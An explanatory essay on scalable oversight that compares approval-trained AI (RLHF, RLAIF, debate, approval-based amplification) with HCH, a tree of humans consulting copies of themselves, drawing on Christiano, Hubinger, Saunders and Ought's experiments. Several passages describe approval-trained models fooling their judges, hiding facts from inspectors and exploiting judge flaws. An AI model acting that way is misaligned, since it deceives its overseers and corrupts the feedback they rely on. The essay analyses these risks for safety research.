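# Can AI Systems Trained on Human Approval Match Idealised Human Deliberation?

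## What is being compared?

Much of a large language model's final behaviour comes from training on ratings. After first training the model on text, developers have it produce answers, have a judge score them, and adjust the model to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) if the judge is a person or a second model that predicts how people would score the answers, and reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) if the judge is an AI model that scores them by its own judgment.

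Either way, the training is only as good as the judge, and judging becomes harder once the model knows more than the judge does. Research on this problem is known as scalable oversight, though Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) applies the term to the whole task of aligning models smarter than humans. A long-standing question in the field is whether a system trained to win a judge's approval would do as well as a very large, well-organised group of people thinking through the same problem.

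### Why the judge needs help

A model can be trained to summarise contracts by having it write several summaries of the same contract, which a lawyer then scores. The training algorithm shifts the model towards the summaries that scored better. Over many thousands of rounds, the summaries improve in the lawyer's judgement, but no step in the training measures whether they are correct. If the lawyer overlooks a certain kind of omission, summaries with that omission score as well as complete ones, or better if the omission makes them read more smoothly.

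Cost adds to the difficulty. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) notes that human labels are expensive and machine labels can be brittle. Developers therefore often have to choose between a few careful labels and many doubtful ones.

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes how people become less able to judge performance as tasks get harder. People can demonstrate some tasks, such as labelling a photograph. They cannot do others themselves but can recognise success. For example, nobody can steer an oddly jointed robot through a backflip by hand, but anyone can see whether it landed one. On still harder tasks, an answer may have flaws too subtle for a person to spot, so someone or something has to point them out. But that criticism may itself be mistaken in a way that also needs pointing out, and so on.

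Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) described tasks of this last sort as "beyond human scale" in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*. One of their examples is setting economic policy. A person cannot take in enough of the economy to judge whether a policy is good. One could wait several years and measure growth, but a model trained on such infrequent feedback would learn very slowly. The usual alternative is to train on a proxy that can be measured quickly, such as user satisfaction, but training hard on a proxy tends to produce whatever scores well on it.

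Faulty verdicts already occur in practice. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026), physicists re-examined questions that a leading model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had failed at every attempt according to the benchmark's own grader. On three benchmarks drawn from public exercises and examinations, they traced 148 of 152 such failures to the question, the answer key or the grader, and four to the model. One grader gave no credit for a rope tension of P/(3√6) because the key had √6P/18, which is the same quantity. Many of these graders were mechanical rules, and human experts could still correct their mistakes, but for harder work there may be no expert able to do so.

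Errors of this kind would matter less if they were random, but training makes them systematic. Mistakes that the judge catches earn low scores and become rarer, so the mistakes that remain tend to be ones the judge misses. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) makes this argument about AI agents doing alignment research, whose errors would tend to be the ones human reviewers are least likely to notice.

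Having the model explain itself does not help much either. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested people on little-known scientific and technical developments. Before any help, participants picked the true statement from a pair 51.3% of the time. After a single AI expert argued for one of the two statements, which might be the false one, they picked the true one 48.8% of the time. Researchers call this arrangement consultancy, and it is the usual baseline in oversight experiments.

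### Amplification and HCH

The proposals compared here respond by giving the judge AI assistance. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) describes them as using AI capabilities to amplify the signal from human judgment. In *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020), Evan Hubinger, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, writes the basic step as Amp(M), where Amp stands for amplification. In this step, a human H answers a question with access to a model M.

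In Christiano and colleagues' version, H receives a question Q and thinks of a sub-question Q₁ that would help answer it. M supplies an answer A₁. H may ask further sub-questions, up to some fixed number k, and then writes the final answer A. Amp(M) is therefore a team of one person and several calls to a model, and the hope is that the team does better than the model alone. The improvement need not be large or efficient. If ten copies of a model under human direction do 10% better than one copy, the model can already learn from them.

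Now suppose that M answers every sub-question exactly as H would, if H also had such a model to consult. H is then in effect consulting a copy of H, who can consult further copies, without end. Paul Christiano, posting as paulfchristiano (2018), in *Humans Consulting HCH*, named this arrangement HCH, an acronym that contains itself: "Humans Consulting HCH". In the notation above, HCH is a fixed point of amplification:

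HCH = Amp(HCH)

An example makes it less dizzying. A health official wants to know whether a clinical trial shows that a new drug prevents strokes, and attaches the trial's long report. The person at the top of the tree has an hour. Instead of reading the whole report, that person asks three sub-questions, and the people who receive them ask more:

- Was the comparison between the two groups fair?
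  - Did chance alone decide who received the drug?
  - Did similar numbers of patients drop out of each group?
- Is the difference in strokes larger than luck would explain?
  - How many strokes did each group have?
  - How often would luck alone produce a gap of that size?
- Would the result hold for the patients who will actually take the drug?
  - Whom did the trial enrol?
  - How do those people differ from ordinary stroke patients?

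Each question goes to a fresh copy of the same person, who can look up the relevant pages and also has an hour. The copy asked about dropouts finds two numbers in a table and replies at once. The copy asked whether the comparison was fair waits for the replies to its own two questions and combines them. Suppose three answers reach the person at the top: the comparison was fair, luck would rarely produce such a gap, and the trial enrolled almost nobody over seventy. That person, who has never seen the tables, then writes that the drug prevents strokes in patients under seventy and that the trial does not settle whether it does so in older ones.

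The tree has to stop somewhere, because if everyone passed the question on unchanged, nobody would work on it. Vaniver, a commenter on paulfchristiano's post, gave a rule that avoids this: each person answers the question if they can, and otherwise splits it into smaller ones and combines the answers. For example, someone trying to prove a theorem might see that it would follow from three lemmas and give each to a copy. Those copies may need further lemmas, and so on until a copy gets one that is easy to prove. If the questions go round in circles, HCH has no unique definition, because several different sets of answers can satisfy the equation. Christiano conceded this in the comments and added that it takes work to rule out the bad ones.

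HCH is also a family of trees, because its output depends on which human fills it and how long each copy has to think. A tree of careful statisticians with a day each differs from a tree of laypeople with ten minutes each.

The most natural alternative to HCH is one person with unlimited time, who could spend years learning statistics and come back to the trial as an expert. In HCH, each copy thinks only briefly about a small piece of the question, so the whole succeeds only if the question can be divided into pieces that small. HCH is still the more useful standard, though the long-lived thinker may sound like the better ideal. It has a precise definition, and we can reason about what such a tree would and would not work out. It is harder to say what a person would be like after ten thousand years of thought, or whether we would still trust their judgment. Christiano proposed HCH as the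 best available specification of a person's enlightened judgment, but said it had plenty of problems.

### Three ways to train a model

Imitative amplification repeatedly trains M to copy the answers of Amp(M). M is useless at first, so it learns to answer as an unaided human would. In the next round, the human has helpers who answer like unaided humans, and M learns to copy that two-level team in a single step. Each round adds a level, and in the limit of infinite data, model size and training time, the process reaches HCH.

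Christiano and colleagues ran the loop on five toy problems, such as finding the distance between two points in a network of 64 points. Their model learned almost as fast from amplification as from the correct answers. But a hand-written program split up the questions instead of a human, so the experiment didn't test whether people can split up the questions that matter.

In approval-based amplification, the assisted human, Amp(M), scores answers that M proposes instead of writing answers for M to copy. Training pushes M towards whatever scores highest. In the trial example, M might propose that the drug merely delayed strokes until after the trial ended, a possibility no one in the tree had thought of, and the human would have to decide how much credit the idea deserves. Hubinger points out that the limit of this process is not in general HCH but a different tree, with approval-seeking models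 between the humans.

In debate, two models argue against each other before a judge, and the model the judge prefers gets the reward. Irving and colleagues illustrate this with a choice of holiday destination. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge only has to follow one line of argument, rather than survey everything that bears on the choice. After training, users can take the first debater's answer and skip the argument.

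All of this depends on Irving and colleagues' claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". This is an empirical claim, and whether it holds will vary with the subject. The results of Carro and colleagues' experiment on little-known science are somewhat encouraging, as human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% when they read a debate. Their initial accuracy was low partly because the researchers arranged for about half of them to start with a false belief about the topic.

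Debate belongs on the approval side of the comparison because a judge's verdict supplies the reward. In approval-based amplification, the judge gets help from a model that has no stake in the judge's decision about that particular sub-question, at least if training has gone as intended. In debate, the help comes from two models that are each trained to win, and the safeguard is that their goals conflict.

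### Two kinds of competitiveness

To ask which method "performs better" is to ask two things at once, and Hubinger separates them. Training competitiveness is about the process: could a team with a reasonable lead over its rivals afford to train this way without throwing the lead away? Performance competitiveness is about the product. Supposing the training succeeds, does the finished system do the work that people want from advanced AI? (He also grades each proposal on two questions of safety, whether the training objective is a good one and whether the resulting model really pursues it.)

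The distinction matters because, in practice, most training methods plateau, and they do so at different levels of performance. If more training always improved performance, a weak system would just be one that needed more training.

In a recent experiment, training with debate gave a slightly better product by a slower process. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Google model on mathematics problems with a weaker model as judge. In one arm the judge saw only the proposed solution; in the other it also saw objections from a critic trained to argue against the solution. Accuracy on new problems peaked at 74.7% with the critic and 72.6% without. Training with the critic took longer to reach its peak because the researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter, to keep the contest between solver and critic stable, and used only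 half of each batch to teach the model to solve problems.

The comparison between approval and HCH is mostly about performance, and Hubinger leaves it open. Models that maximise approval might produce ideas or arguments that no human would ever have come up with. If people are much better at recognising good ideas than at having them, an approval-trained system should outperform one that imitates a tree of humans. But it might also produce bad ideas that sound convincing, which would lower performance. A bad idea that fails its first test does little to mislead anyone about the system. However, if the flaws take a very long time to show, Hubinger warns that approval training "might initially look a lot better" than it is.

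## What does training on approval produce in the limit, and why was it proposed?

In both imitation and approval training, a human works with the current model, and the next model learns from what that team writes (imitation) or the scores it gives (approval). Working through a few rounds shows why the two methods lead to different results.

### Unrolling the two loops

Call the untrained model M₀. In imitative amplification, each round adds a level to the tree of humans, so three rounds of perfect copying give:

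M₃ = Amp(M₂) = Amp(Amp(M₁)) = Amp(Amp(Amp(M₀)))

M₀ appears only at the bottom of the tree. Once the tree is deep enough for people to settle every question before it reaches the bottom, M₀ no longer affects the answers and another round changes nothing. The model has then reached HCH. Hubinger stresses that this limit is attractive for safety because everyone in the tree is a person, and developers can control what those people do.

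In approval-based amplification, the human scores answers instead of writing them. Perfect training then gives:

Mₙ₊₁(Q) = the answer to Q that scores highest with a human who consults Mₙ

Suppose the question is whether the trial shows that the drug prevents strokes. M₁ gives the answer that an unaided person would score highest after an hour's reading. In the next round, the person judging can consult M₁. They might ask whether the comparison between the two groups was fair, and M₁ would give the reply that an unaided person would score highest. M₂ then learns to give the answers that this assisted person scores highest. The pattern continues, with each new model maximising the approval of a person who consults the previous one.

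In the approval tree, a search for the most approved reply takes place at every level, so whenever a judge asks for help, the help is itself the reply that scored best with an earlier judge. This differs from the simpler procedure of asking HCH to rate every candidate answer and keeping the one it rates highest. That procedure would search only once, at the top, and all the judge's helpers would be people answering sub-questions.

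The extra searches matter if judges make mistakes. Suppose a sub-question has a million possible replies, and ten of them are wrong but would score higher than the right one. Someone writing a reply in the ordinary way would seldom write one of the ten, but a perfect search for the highest score would return one every time, and the judge one level up would rely on it.

To get the answer that HCH would most approve of, a developer would have to do the two kinds of training separately. They would first run imitative amplification until a model approximates HCH, then freeze that model and train a second one to maximise the first one's approval.

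Approval training has its own fixed-point equation, in which M gives the answers that a human who consults M rates highest. But the equation alone barely constrains M. If the human only repeated the model's verdicts, any model that consistently rated its own answers highest would satisfy it. So what training produces, if it converges at all, depends on how much the humans check for themselves.

Hubinger concludes that it would be quite hard to guarantee anything about such a tree, because one would have to understand many different models, each maximising the approval of a different subtree. Approval training also directly rewards a model for fooling its judge, so the model might learn to hide facts when the same judge inspects it for dangerous behaviour. But Hubinger also suggests that if approval training makes the model a more informative helper, the human it helps may become a better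 inspector.

### Scoring by distance

In theory, one version of approval training does produce HCH. The human writes an answer before seeing the model's, then scores the model's answer by how close it is to their own. An exact copy gets the top score, so a model that maximises the score imitates the human.

The human still reads the model's answer before scoring it, and this is the weak point. Christiano's *Abstract approval-direction* raises the general worry that training on human ratings optimises outputs so that "merely viewing them will distort the human's judgment". Suppose the person judging the stroke trial has written that the drug works in patients under seventy and that the trial doesn't settle whether it works in older ones. The model's answer says that the drug works at all ages and explains smoothly why the few older patients in the trial are enough evidence. The person may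 decide that this is more or less what they meant and score it as a close match. The score then depends on how persuasive the answer is, as it does in ordinary approval training.

Even if the human could score distance without being swayed, the method would lose the main advantage of approval. If the human had not thought that the drug might merely have delayed strokes until after the trial ended, an answer based on that idea would score badly, however good it was.

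### Why approval looked attractive

Christiano first became interested in approval as an alternative to giving AI systems goals. *Approval directed agents* describes an agent, Arthur, that estimates how highly a human, Hugh, would rate each possible action after considering it at length, and takes the action with the highest expected rating. In chess, Arthur would play the moves Hugh would think good, whereas an agent whose goal is to win should play the moves that are actually good. The quality of Arthur's decisions is therefore limited by his own ability or Hugh's, whichever is lower.

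Hugh's judgment can far exceed what he could do himself in real time, so this is a better arrangement than it sounds. Most of his ratings are hypothetical, so they can reflect more thought than anyone would have time to give each decision. He can rate small steps, such as which line of play to explore next, and the combined result may be much smarter than he is. Earlier versions of Arthur can also advise him. Mistakes would tend to be mild. If Hugh rated actions apathetically, Arthur would become careless, whereas an agent with a slightly wrong goal might work against its users.

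Hugh also does not need to know which action will turn out best. In *Abstract approval-direction*'s example, an AI chooses between two boxes, one of which holds a diamond. Hugh only has to work out which box is more likely to hold it, given the AI's evidence and the time it has to think. That still requires him to know everything relevant that the AI knows, and the essay leaves open whether people could learn that much in, for example, a week of work with AI assistants.

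Hugh should also make his ratings reflect the stakes. Suppose Arthur comes to a bridge that he thinks has a 1% chance of collapsing, and he believes Hugh knows whether it will. If Hugh gives the best action a 1 and everything else a 0, crossing has an expected rating of 0.99 and turning back 0.01, so Arthur crosses. If Hugh instead gave 1 for a safe crossing, 0 for a collapse and 0.995 for turning back, Arthur would turn back.

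The harder problem is that an agent maximising Hugh's ratings might find actions that he rates highly only because he misunderstands them. Christiano hoped that Hugh would also approve the individual steps of Arthur's reasoning, so that Arthur would never go looking for Hugh's errors. That requires some control over how the agent reasons, and *Approval directed agents* concedes that a search over agents treated as black boxes would not provide it. Researchers are still developing approval-based methods. In 2025, David Lindner of Google DeepMind discussed one of them, MONA ("Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval"), on the podcast AXRP.

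### The trouble with copying

Christiano's *Against mimicry* points out that copying the human, which might seem simpler than training on approval, loses its safety guarantee as soon as the copy is imperfect. A perfect copy never does anything its user would not do, which rules out most catastrophes in a way that anyone can understand.

His example is a human teaching a robot to stack blocks. The human succeeds in about three seconds 95% of the time, and the pile collapses the other 5%. The robot needs ten seconds to stack the blocks, but it can fail in a way that looks just like the human's failures. He asks what the robot should do to imitate the human as closely as possible.

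To match the human as closely as possible, the robot should fail every time. Suppose it fails with probability p and otherwise succeeds slowly. The human never takes ten seconds, so the two behave alike only when both fail, which has probability 0.05 × p. This is highest when p is 1, but even then they match on only one trial in twenty. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the gap between two probability distributions, gives the same result. Measured from the robot's behaviour to the human's, it is infinite if the robot ever does something the human never does, and the natural logarithm of 20, or about 3, if the robot always fails. Training the robot to fool an observer who tries to tell the two apart would also favour failure, because a slow success reveals the robot, whereas the human sometimes collapses the pile too.

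The user wants the robot to stack the blocks slowly, which the human never does. Something similar could happen with written answers. Suppose a team usually writes a careful analysis of a trial and occasionally writes "I couldn't tell". A model that can't reproduce the analysis, but could write a plainer one that is still useful, may imitate the team most closely by always writing "I couldn't tell".

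Christiano was mainly thinking of amplification. A robot might catch up with a human, but in imitative amplification each round makes the human's team more capable, so a model of fixed size will eventually be unable to copy it. Too little training data, or training that gets stuck, could cause this sooner.

One reply is that the overseer could simplify its answers, as a teacher does for a child. It would make the lessons harder until the model stopped learning well, then back off and try another way of improving. Christiano's *Mimicry and meeting halfway* describes a similar procedure with Hugh, Arthur and a second AI called Eva. Hugh always performs the task properly, but tries to make his work look like Arthur's. Training rewards Arthur for looking like Hugh, and rewards Eva for telling them apart. With the blocks, Hugh would learn to take ten seconds, and Arthur would then have a success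 he could copy.

This also avoids the objection to distance-scoring. In the version meant for everyday use, Hugh writes his answer without seeing Arthur's, and Eva compares the two. For that to work, Hugh must understand Eva's judgements well enough to know what she would accept as Arthur's work.

The drawback is weaker performance, because Arthur can learn only what he and Hugh can both do in ways that Eva cannot tell apart. Christiano calls this the "intersection" of their abilities. If Hugh can only walk and Arthur can only crawl, Arthur cannot learn to move at all. Arthur would also lose any ideas that he could have but Hugh could not, and such ideas were a large part of the case for training on approval.

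Another possible repair is a better measure of distance. The Wasserstein distance measures how far one would have to shift the outcomes in one distribution to turn it into another. On a sensible scale, a ten-second success lies close to a three-second one, so the robot would do best to stack slowly. People can easily say which outcomes are close when the task is stacking blocks, but it is much harder to say whether a clear explanation with one wrong figure is closer to the ideal than a muddled one with every figure right. Someone has to judge, and if a human does, the model is training on human ratings again. *Against mimicry* falls back on maximisation as the only response that "we really understand at the moment". The AI could, for instance, maximise a rater's score for how well it reproduces the intended behaviour.

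### Ought's change of course

Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) gives the same argument among its reasons for a change of method. Ought, a non-profit, was testing these schemes with human participants because the models of the time could not do the work. Until March 2019, participants split up tasks. To list the nouns in a sentence, for example, they would divide the job, delegate the parts and combine the results. After that, they split up the judging instead, deciding, for example, whether "dog" or "cat" was the better answer. Ought explained that demonstrations show a model what to do, but a model that cannot copy them exactly also needs information about which of its imperfect attempts are better, which a judge's preferences provide directly.

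Two of Ought's other reasons concern performance. First, if an expert or a trained model can already answer a question well, it makes sense to use that ability rather than recreate it from small human steps, as long as someone can evaluate the result. Second, evaluating a result is often easier than producing it. Checking a finished Sudoku, for example, takes far less skill than solving one. Hubinger suggests that training on approval could also be faster, because human approval could carry more information than an automatic measure of distance from a human's answer. He adds that a powerful language model might measure that distance well enough to remove this advantage.

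Ought also found that splitting up any interesting task took an extremely large tree of work. Its researchers considered letting experts stand in for whole branches, with an adversary choosing which branches to open up, and realised that this was already close to splitting up the evaluation. But the change did not solve the size problem. In one evaluation tree, 22 participants worked on 195 assignments covering 42 sub-questions and had not answered the top-level question after more than two months. By autumn 2019, Ought had not yet shown that the new method worked reliably. Of Ought's four reasons for the change, tree size looks the weakest in hindsight, while the argument about imperfect copying did not depend on the experiments' results.

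### Are the two methods really different?

William Saunders (posting as William_S, 2019) argued in *Reinforcement Learning in the Iterated Amplification Framework* that the choice between imitation and approval makes less difference than it seems to, because with unlimited computing power both can perform the same tasks in much the same way.

He compared two ways of updating a model on a question. What he called the imitation update starts with the model's own answer, draws other candidates, has the amplified model score each one, and trains the model to output the best one found. The approval update draws an answer from the model, scores it, and adjusts the model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. With enough candidates and perfect training, both end at the answer with the highest score.

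Two commenters objected that neither of these is imitation. Wei Dai pointed out that an imitator should give the answer that the amplified model would give. If the amplified model deliberately limits its search, perhaps for safety, and misses the highest-scoring candidate, the imitator should miss it too. Rohin Shah agreed, and said that real imitation could mean collecting the amplified model's answers to many questions and training on them.

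They have the stronger argument about what imitation means, but Saunders replied that he had in mind a human who may do anything, including search through every possible answer for the one that scores highest. HCH could carry out this search. Someone could ask one copy for the best answer beginning with A, another for the best beginning with B, and so on. Each copy would do the same for the next letter, until the copies at the bottom had complete answers to score. The tree would be absurdly large for answers of a hundred characters, but HCH has no size limit. If people worked this way on every question, every reply in the tree would be chosen because it scored highest on approval. HCH would then have the same weakness as the approval tree, even though it contained only humans.

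So the difference between the two methods depends partly on what the people in the tree may do. Saunders accepted that one could tell them to search only in limited ways. He thought that this might be hard to do without making the system less capable, and that someone would first have to work out what a safe limited search looks like.

Wei Dai also asked what would happen if the judge had a flaw. With enough training, the process would eventually try an answer that exploits the flaw, reward it, and make it more likely next time. He suggested replacing maximisation with quantilisation, which means picking at random from, for example, the best 1% of ordinary answers instead of searching for the best one. Saunders agreed about the danger but thought that imitation shared it. He hoped the judge could think harder about each new candidate as the search went on, so that it would never approve a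 bad one, but he admitted that this still had to be worked out.

Even if both methods involve searching, it may matter who does it. A person in the tree knows the particular question and can decide how many candidates to look at, or avoid the kind most likely to trigger a known weakness in the judge. A training algorithm searches blindly, within limits that a developer set beforehand. Christiano gave this difference less weight, arguing that a competitive system must be able to search for high-scoring actions, so developers will need judges that can withstand such a search whichever method they choose. Developers can also restrict approval training, for instance by letting the judge accept only direct quotations from a text that a human wrote.

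Saunders expected each method to have advantages when computing power is limited. A system trained by imitation could learn faster from good human demonstrations because it does not have to explore, and its results should be less surprising. Training on approval could work better where the demonstrations are poor or hard to copy exactly. It could teach a system to split up problems better than its teachers did, though the freedom that allows this could also take the system far from anything they had demonstrated. He was most optimistic about combining the two.

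## How much could a tree of deliberating humans achieve?

To judge whether approval training would beat HCH, we need some idea of how good HCH would be. Nobody can build one, but people can ask whether hard intellectual work can be split into pieces small enough for someone to finish in an hour or a day. The factored cognition hypothesis is the claim that it can.

The pieces have to be self-contained. If the task is a hard physics problem, each piece must make sense to someone who has never seen the problem and may not know that it is about physics. Ordinary teamwork is easier because everyone knows what the team is working on. A hundred people can also do anything that one of them could do in a month, by leaving that person alone for a month. The time limit in HCH rules this out because no copy has that long.

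The hypothesis has a weak and a strong version. The weak version holds that for any hard question there is a tree of sub-questions that leads to the right answer and that humans could check step by step. The strong version adds that humans could find the tree themselves. HCH needs the strong version, because the people in it decide what to ask. Debate needs only the weak one, because the debaters have to find the tree. A big enough HCH could try every possible tree until one passed the check, so the weak version arguably implies the strong one. However, this would be a search for whatever the checkers approve of, which brings back the weakness of approval training.

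The size of the gap between the two versions matters a lot for approval training, which only requires people to check answers rather than find them.

### Insight that does not come in pieces

*Can HCH epistemically dominate Ramanujan?* (2019) asks whether HCH could know everything known to a theorem-proving AI that thought like Srinivasa Ramanujan, the Indian mathematician famous for sudden and inexplicable insights. Someone once gave him a puzzle about a street with houses numbered from 1 to n, where n is between 50 and 500. The numbers to the left of one house have the same sum as the numbers to its right, and the task is to find that house's number and n.

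The answer is house 204 on a street of 288. Ramanujan instead gave a continued fraction (a fraction whose denominator contains another fraction, and so on) that solved the whole class of such puzzles at once. He said that when he heard the problem, he knew the answer was a continued fraction, asked himself which one, and it came to him. A tree of people could find house 204 by giving each of the 451 possible street lengths to a different person. It is much harder to think of sub-questions that would have led them to the continued fraction.

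Mathematicians have since proved nearly all of Ramanujan's roughly 3,900 results, so explicit reasoning could check them. The post doubts only that explicit reasoning could have produced them. If that doubt is correct, the weak version of the hypothesis holds for Ramanujan's mathematics, but the strong version fails.

One commenter on *Can HCH epistemically dominate Ramanujan?* suggested that HCH could study the theorem prover, work out why it succeeds and then reason in the same way. This might take far more work than running the prover, since the people would have to understand an opaque algorithm and perhaps invent the theory that explains it. Another replied that Ramanujan did not think so differently from other brilliant mathematicians, so anything that could imitate winners of the Fields Medal, a top prize in mathematics, could imitate him too. That may well be true, but it helps HCH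 less than it seems to, because a tree of Fields medallists has their intuition only because each copy already has it. Splitting up the problem adds no intuition and removes the months of thought that often come before an insight.

Christiano responded to worries about creativity by arguing that a tree can also search. If an AI can become creative through trial and error, he argued, amplification can run the same trial and error and learn from the results. He thought the difficult part was running this search without producing something that works against its users.

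### Copies that live for a day

In 2018, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, raised this doubt by asking how any number of copies of an agent could invent Hessian-free optimisation if each copy ran for at most one day. Each would start out knowing arithmetic and be bright enough to understand algebra by the evening.

This method trains neural networks using second derivatives, which describe how a slope changes, without writing out the enormous table of them. Yudkowsky chose it because he knew of no simple metaphor that would explain it well enough for someone to build with it, even though people can picture a second derivative as acceleration.

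Adding copies doesn't obviously help. They can leave notes that grow into a textbook, but each new copy has to learn from it and do some work before the day ends, so if calculus takes a month to learn, no copy will ever know it.

The copies could get round this by acting as the parts of a computer. Each would follow a simple rule and pass on a symbol, and together they would run a program that could do calculus. Yudkowsky called this a "Chinese Room Bureaucracy", after the philosopher John Searle's thought experiment in which someone who knows no Chinese produces fluent Chinese by following rules for handling symbols. The person in Searle's room could help to order a meal in Chinese but could not make the order reflect their own taste. In the same way, the copies' good judgment, which was the reason for trusting HCH, would have no influence on a program that none of them understood.

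The one-day limit comes from the training method. A model needs many examples to imitate, and developers could not collect enough if each took a person a month. Yudkowsky readily granted that a civilisation of long-lived Paul Christianos could do good things.

Christiano agreed that amplification can do no better than a human who thinks for as long as they like. But he expected people to eventually converge on good enough answers, even if each had only a short time. He also said he was not relying on good parts to make a good whole. In his view, systems go wrong when something in them optimises for the wrong thing, so he planned to start with weak agents that don't do this and combine them without introducing it. He thought a tree could do things that looked to him even harder than inventing Hessian-free optimisation, and he wanted to settle the disagreement by experiment.

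The claim about convergence assumes much of what Yudkowsky disputes, namely that progress can build up in notes that a newcomer can absorb in a day. But his example is harsher than it needs to be, because developers could fill the tree with trained mathematicians, who would start the day with decades of learning. Such a tree would get stuck only on ideas that take an expert more than a day to learn from other people's notes. That still rules out a good deal of research mathematics, but the tree could get far beyond algebra.

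Theory has not settled how much a tree of deliberating humans could achieve. *Current thoughts on Paul Christano's research agenda* (2017) objects that no existing model of agents implies that a scheme like HCH would work, and that even if one did, it would be hard to show that humans fit it. Christiano replied that he was aiming for an argument from plausible empirical assumptions backed by very good evidence, and did not expect a formal proof.

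A commenter then proposed defining ideal reasoning as whatever a group of people would conclude if they were given a question in a safe and supportive setting. A practical scheme would pass if its conclusions were close enough to theirs. The commenter doubted that anyone could show this, because nobody can collect the group's eventual conclusions about philosophy, and a scheme that matched them in every test might still differ in rare cases. Christiano answered that an AI only has to be competent and leave people in control while they reflect in whatever way they prefer. Its conclusions don't have to match the group's. This makes safety easier to argue for, but leaves open how competent a tree would be.

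### Bad arguments inside the tree

HCH can be misled even though nobody trains it to win approval. William Saunders's *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification* (2018) describes the danger as an "attack", an input that turns whoever reads it against the system, such as a misleading philosophical argument or blackmail. The attack might come in with the original question, or one copy might stumble on it by chance and then pass it on to others. Larger trees are at greater risk. If each copy independently has a one-in-a-million chance of going wrong, a tree of a million copies has a 63% chance of containing at least one that does.

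Persuasive but false messages can spread up the tree even if nobody in it is malicious. Suppose someone deep in the stroke-trial tree is asked only how many patients dropped out, but replies with a gripping argument that the sponsor hid several deaths and that the person at the top urgently needs to know. If the copy one level up finds the argument convincing, it passes the message on. Only messages that persuade people keep rising, so in a very large tree the ones that reach the top may be extremely persuasive, whether or not they are true. In the extreme, the equation HCH = Amp(HCH) has a solution in which the answer to every question is a text that persuades its reader to repeat it.

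HCH still has an advantage over approval training here, because nothing in it searches for such messages. But the advantage shrinks as the tree grows and people write more of them by chance.

As a defence, Christiano proposed restricting what each person can see. Saunders calls someone who can read anything, for between 15 minutes and a day, a high-bandwidth overseer. A low-bandwidth overseer can read only inputs from a limited set, and passes everything else along unread. Christiano guessed that a set of 10⁸ possible inputs would probably be safe and a set of 10³⁰ probably unsafe. These sizes correspond to messages of about 10 and 38 words of ordinary English. If the set is small enough, developers can try to check that nothing in it would corrupt the overseer.

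Low bandwidth removes much of what a human overseer can contribute. A low-bandwidth overseer could be replaced by a list of their responses to every possible input, so anyone who doubts that a vast organisation of such lists could do a task should also doubt that a low-bandwidth tree could. People know many things that they can use only when they see a whole problem. For example, a translator who sees only a few words at a time can't judge how the whole sentence reads.

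Christiano thought that a tree could sometimes recover the ability in another way. He had played three rounds of a game in which two people argue about what is in a picture that the judge cannot see. One player says it shows a cat because it has pointy ears, then that the left ear consists of two lines meeting at 60 degrees. The claims get narrower until the players disagree about a single pixel, which the judge may look at. Christiano believed the honest player could win quite easily, which would mean that low-bandwidth overseers could classify the picture.

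That is encouraging for pictures, where every claim can be reduced to claims about pixels, but it is less clear what would play that role in a philosophical argument. Saunders concluded that people would have to work out how to reason explicitly, including about philosophy, before an AI could learn it from them, and this made him more nervous about the whole approach. The restriction may also fail to keep the tree safe. The tree as a whole could run a harmful program while each copy handled a harmless-looking fragment and saw too little to notice.

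Hubinger is sceptical that low-bandwidth trees can do much. His case for the safety of high-bandwidth trees depends on instructing the people in them not to do things like run arbitrary programs. A critic objected that a tree might need to run such programs to do anything complicated. Hubinger replied that this was a reason to doubt HCH's competitiveness, not its safety. The critic answered that safety would then be trivial, since one could instruct the humans to answer only simple arithmetic questions. Calling HCH safe therefore means little without also specifying how capable it is.

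Hubinger accepted the point and said he had really meant that a tree of actual people with careful instructions is more likely to be uncompetitive than unsafe. This concession is important for comparing performance, because the version of HCH that makes imitation look safe is restricted, and approval training may outperform a restricted tree much more easily than an unrestricted one.

### Ought's experiments with people

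Companies split up intellectual work all the time, and their experience is not very encouraging. For example, the best fix for a problem with a laser is sometimes a different algorithm, and someone who knows only about lasers won't think of it. If a project needs ten people who constantly explain things to each other, a hundred people with a tenth of the time each would probably fail at it.

HCH would avoid some of the usual obstacles to coordination, because its members are copies of one person with no conflicting interests, and their labour is free. But even people who trust each other find it hard to coordinate. During the pandemic, the members of one shared house spent hours each week negotiating rules about infection risk. They then agreed that anyone could do as they liked if they paid the house a dollar for each "microcovid", a standard unit of risk, and most of the negotiation stopped.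 Everyone had been honest, but they couldn't easily tell how much each activity mattered to someone else. An unlimited supply of free workers might overcome this difficulty, though nobody has shown that it would.

Ought tested the idea directly before it switched to dividing up evaluation. Between September and November 2018, it ran a relay in which 103 volunteer programmers worked on puzzles from Project Euler, a website of mathematical programming problems. Each player worked for ten minutes, then handed their notes and code to someone who had not seen the problem. They started 40 problems, worked for 48 hours in total and solved four.

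That is twelve hours of work for each solved problem, whereas one player working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes. However, the average problem received only 72 minutes of work, so many of the failures may be problems that the players had barely started. One problem passed through 41 players without anyone fixing a one-line error, because the error was hard to find in ten minutes. Another player opened some problems and found ten pages of notes with no clear next step. That player made the most progress when an earlier player had left a self-contained job, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers.

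The relay was a chain, so it tested HCH only loosely. Ought (2020) ran a closer test, in which people judged arguments about Roger Ebert's film reviews. An expert read a review and wrote a claim about it that was either very likely true or very likely false, then built a small tree of supporting claims and quotations. A second expert added quotations to rebut each step. Participants who had not read the review each judged individual steps without seeing the rest of the tree. If they found any step unconvincing, the claim counted as false.

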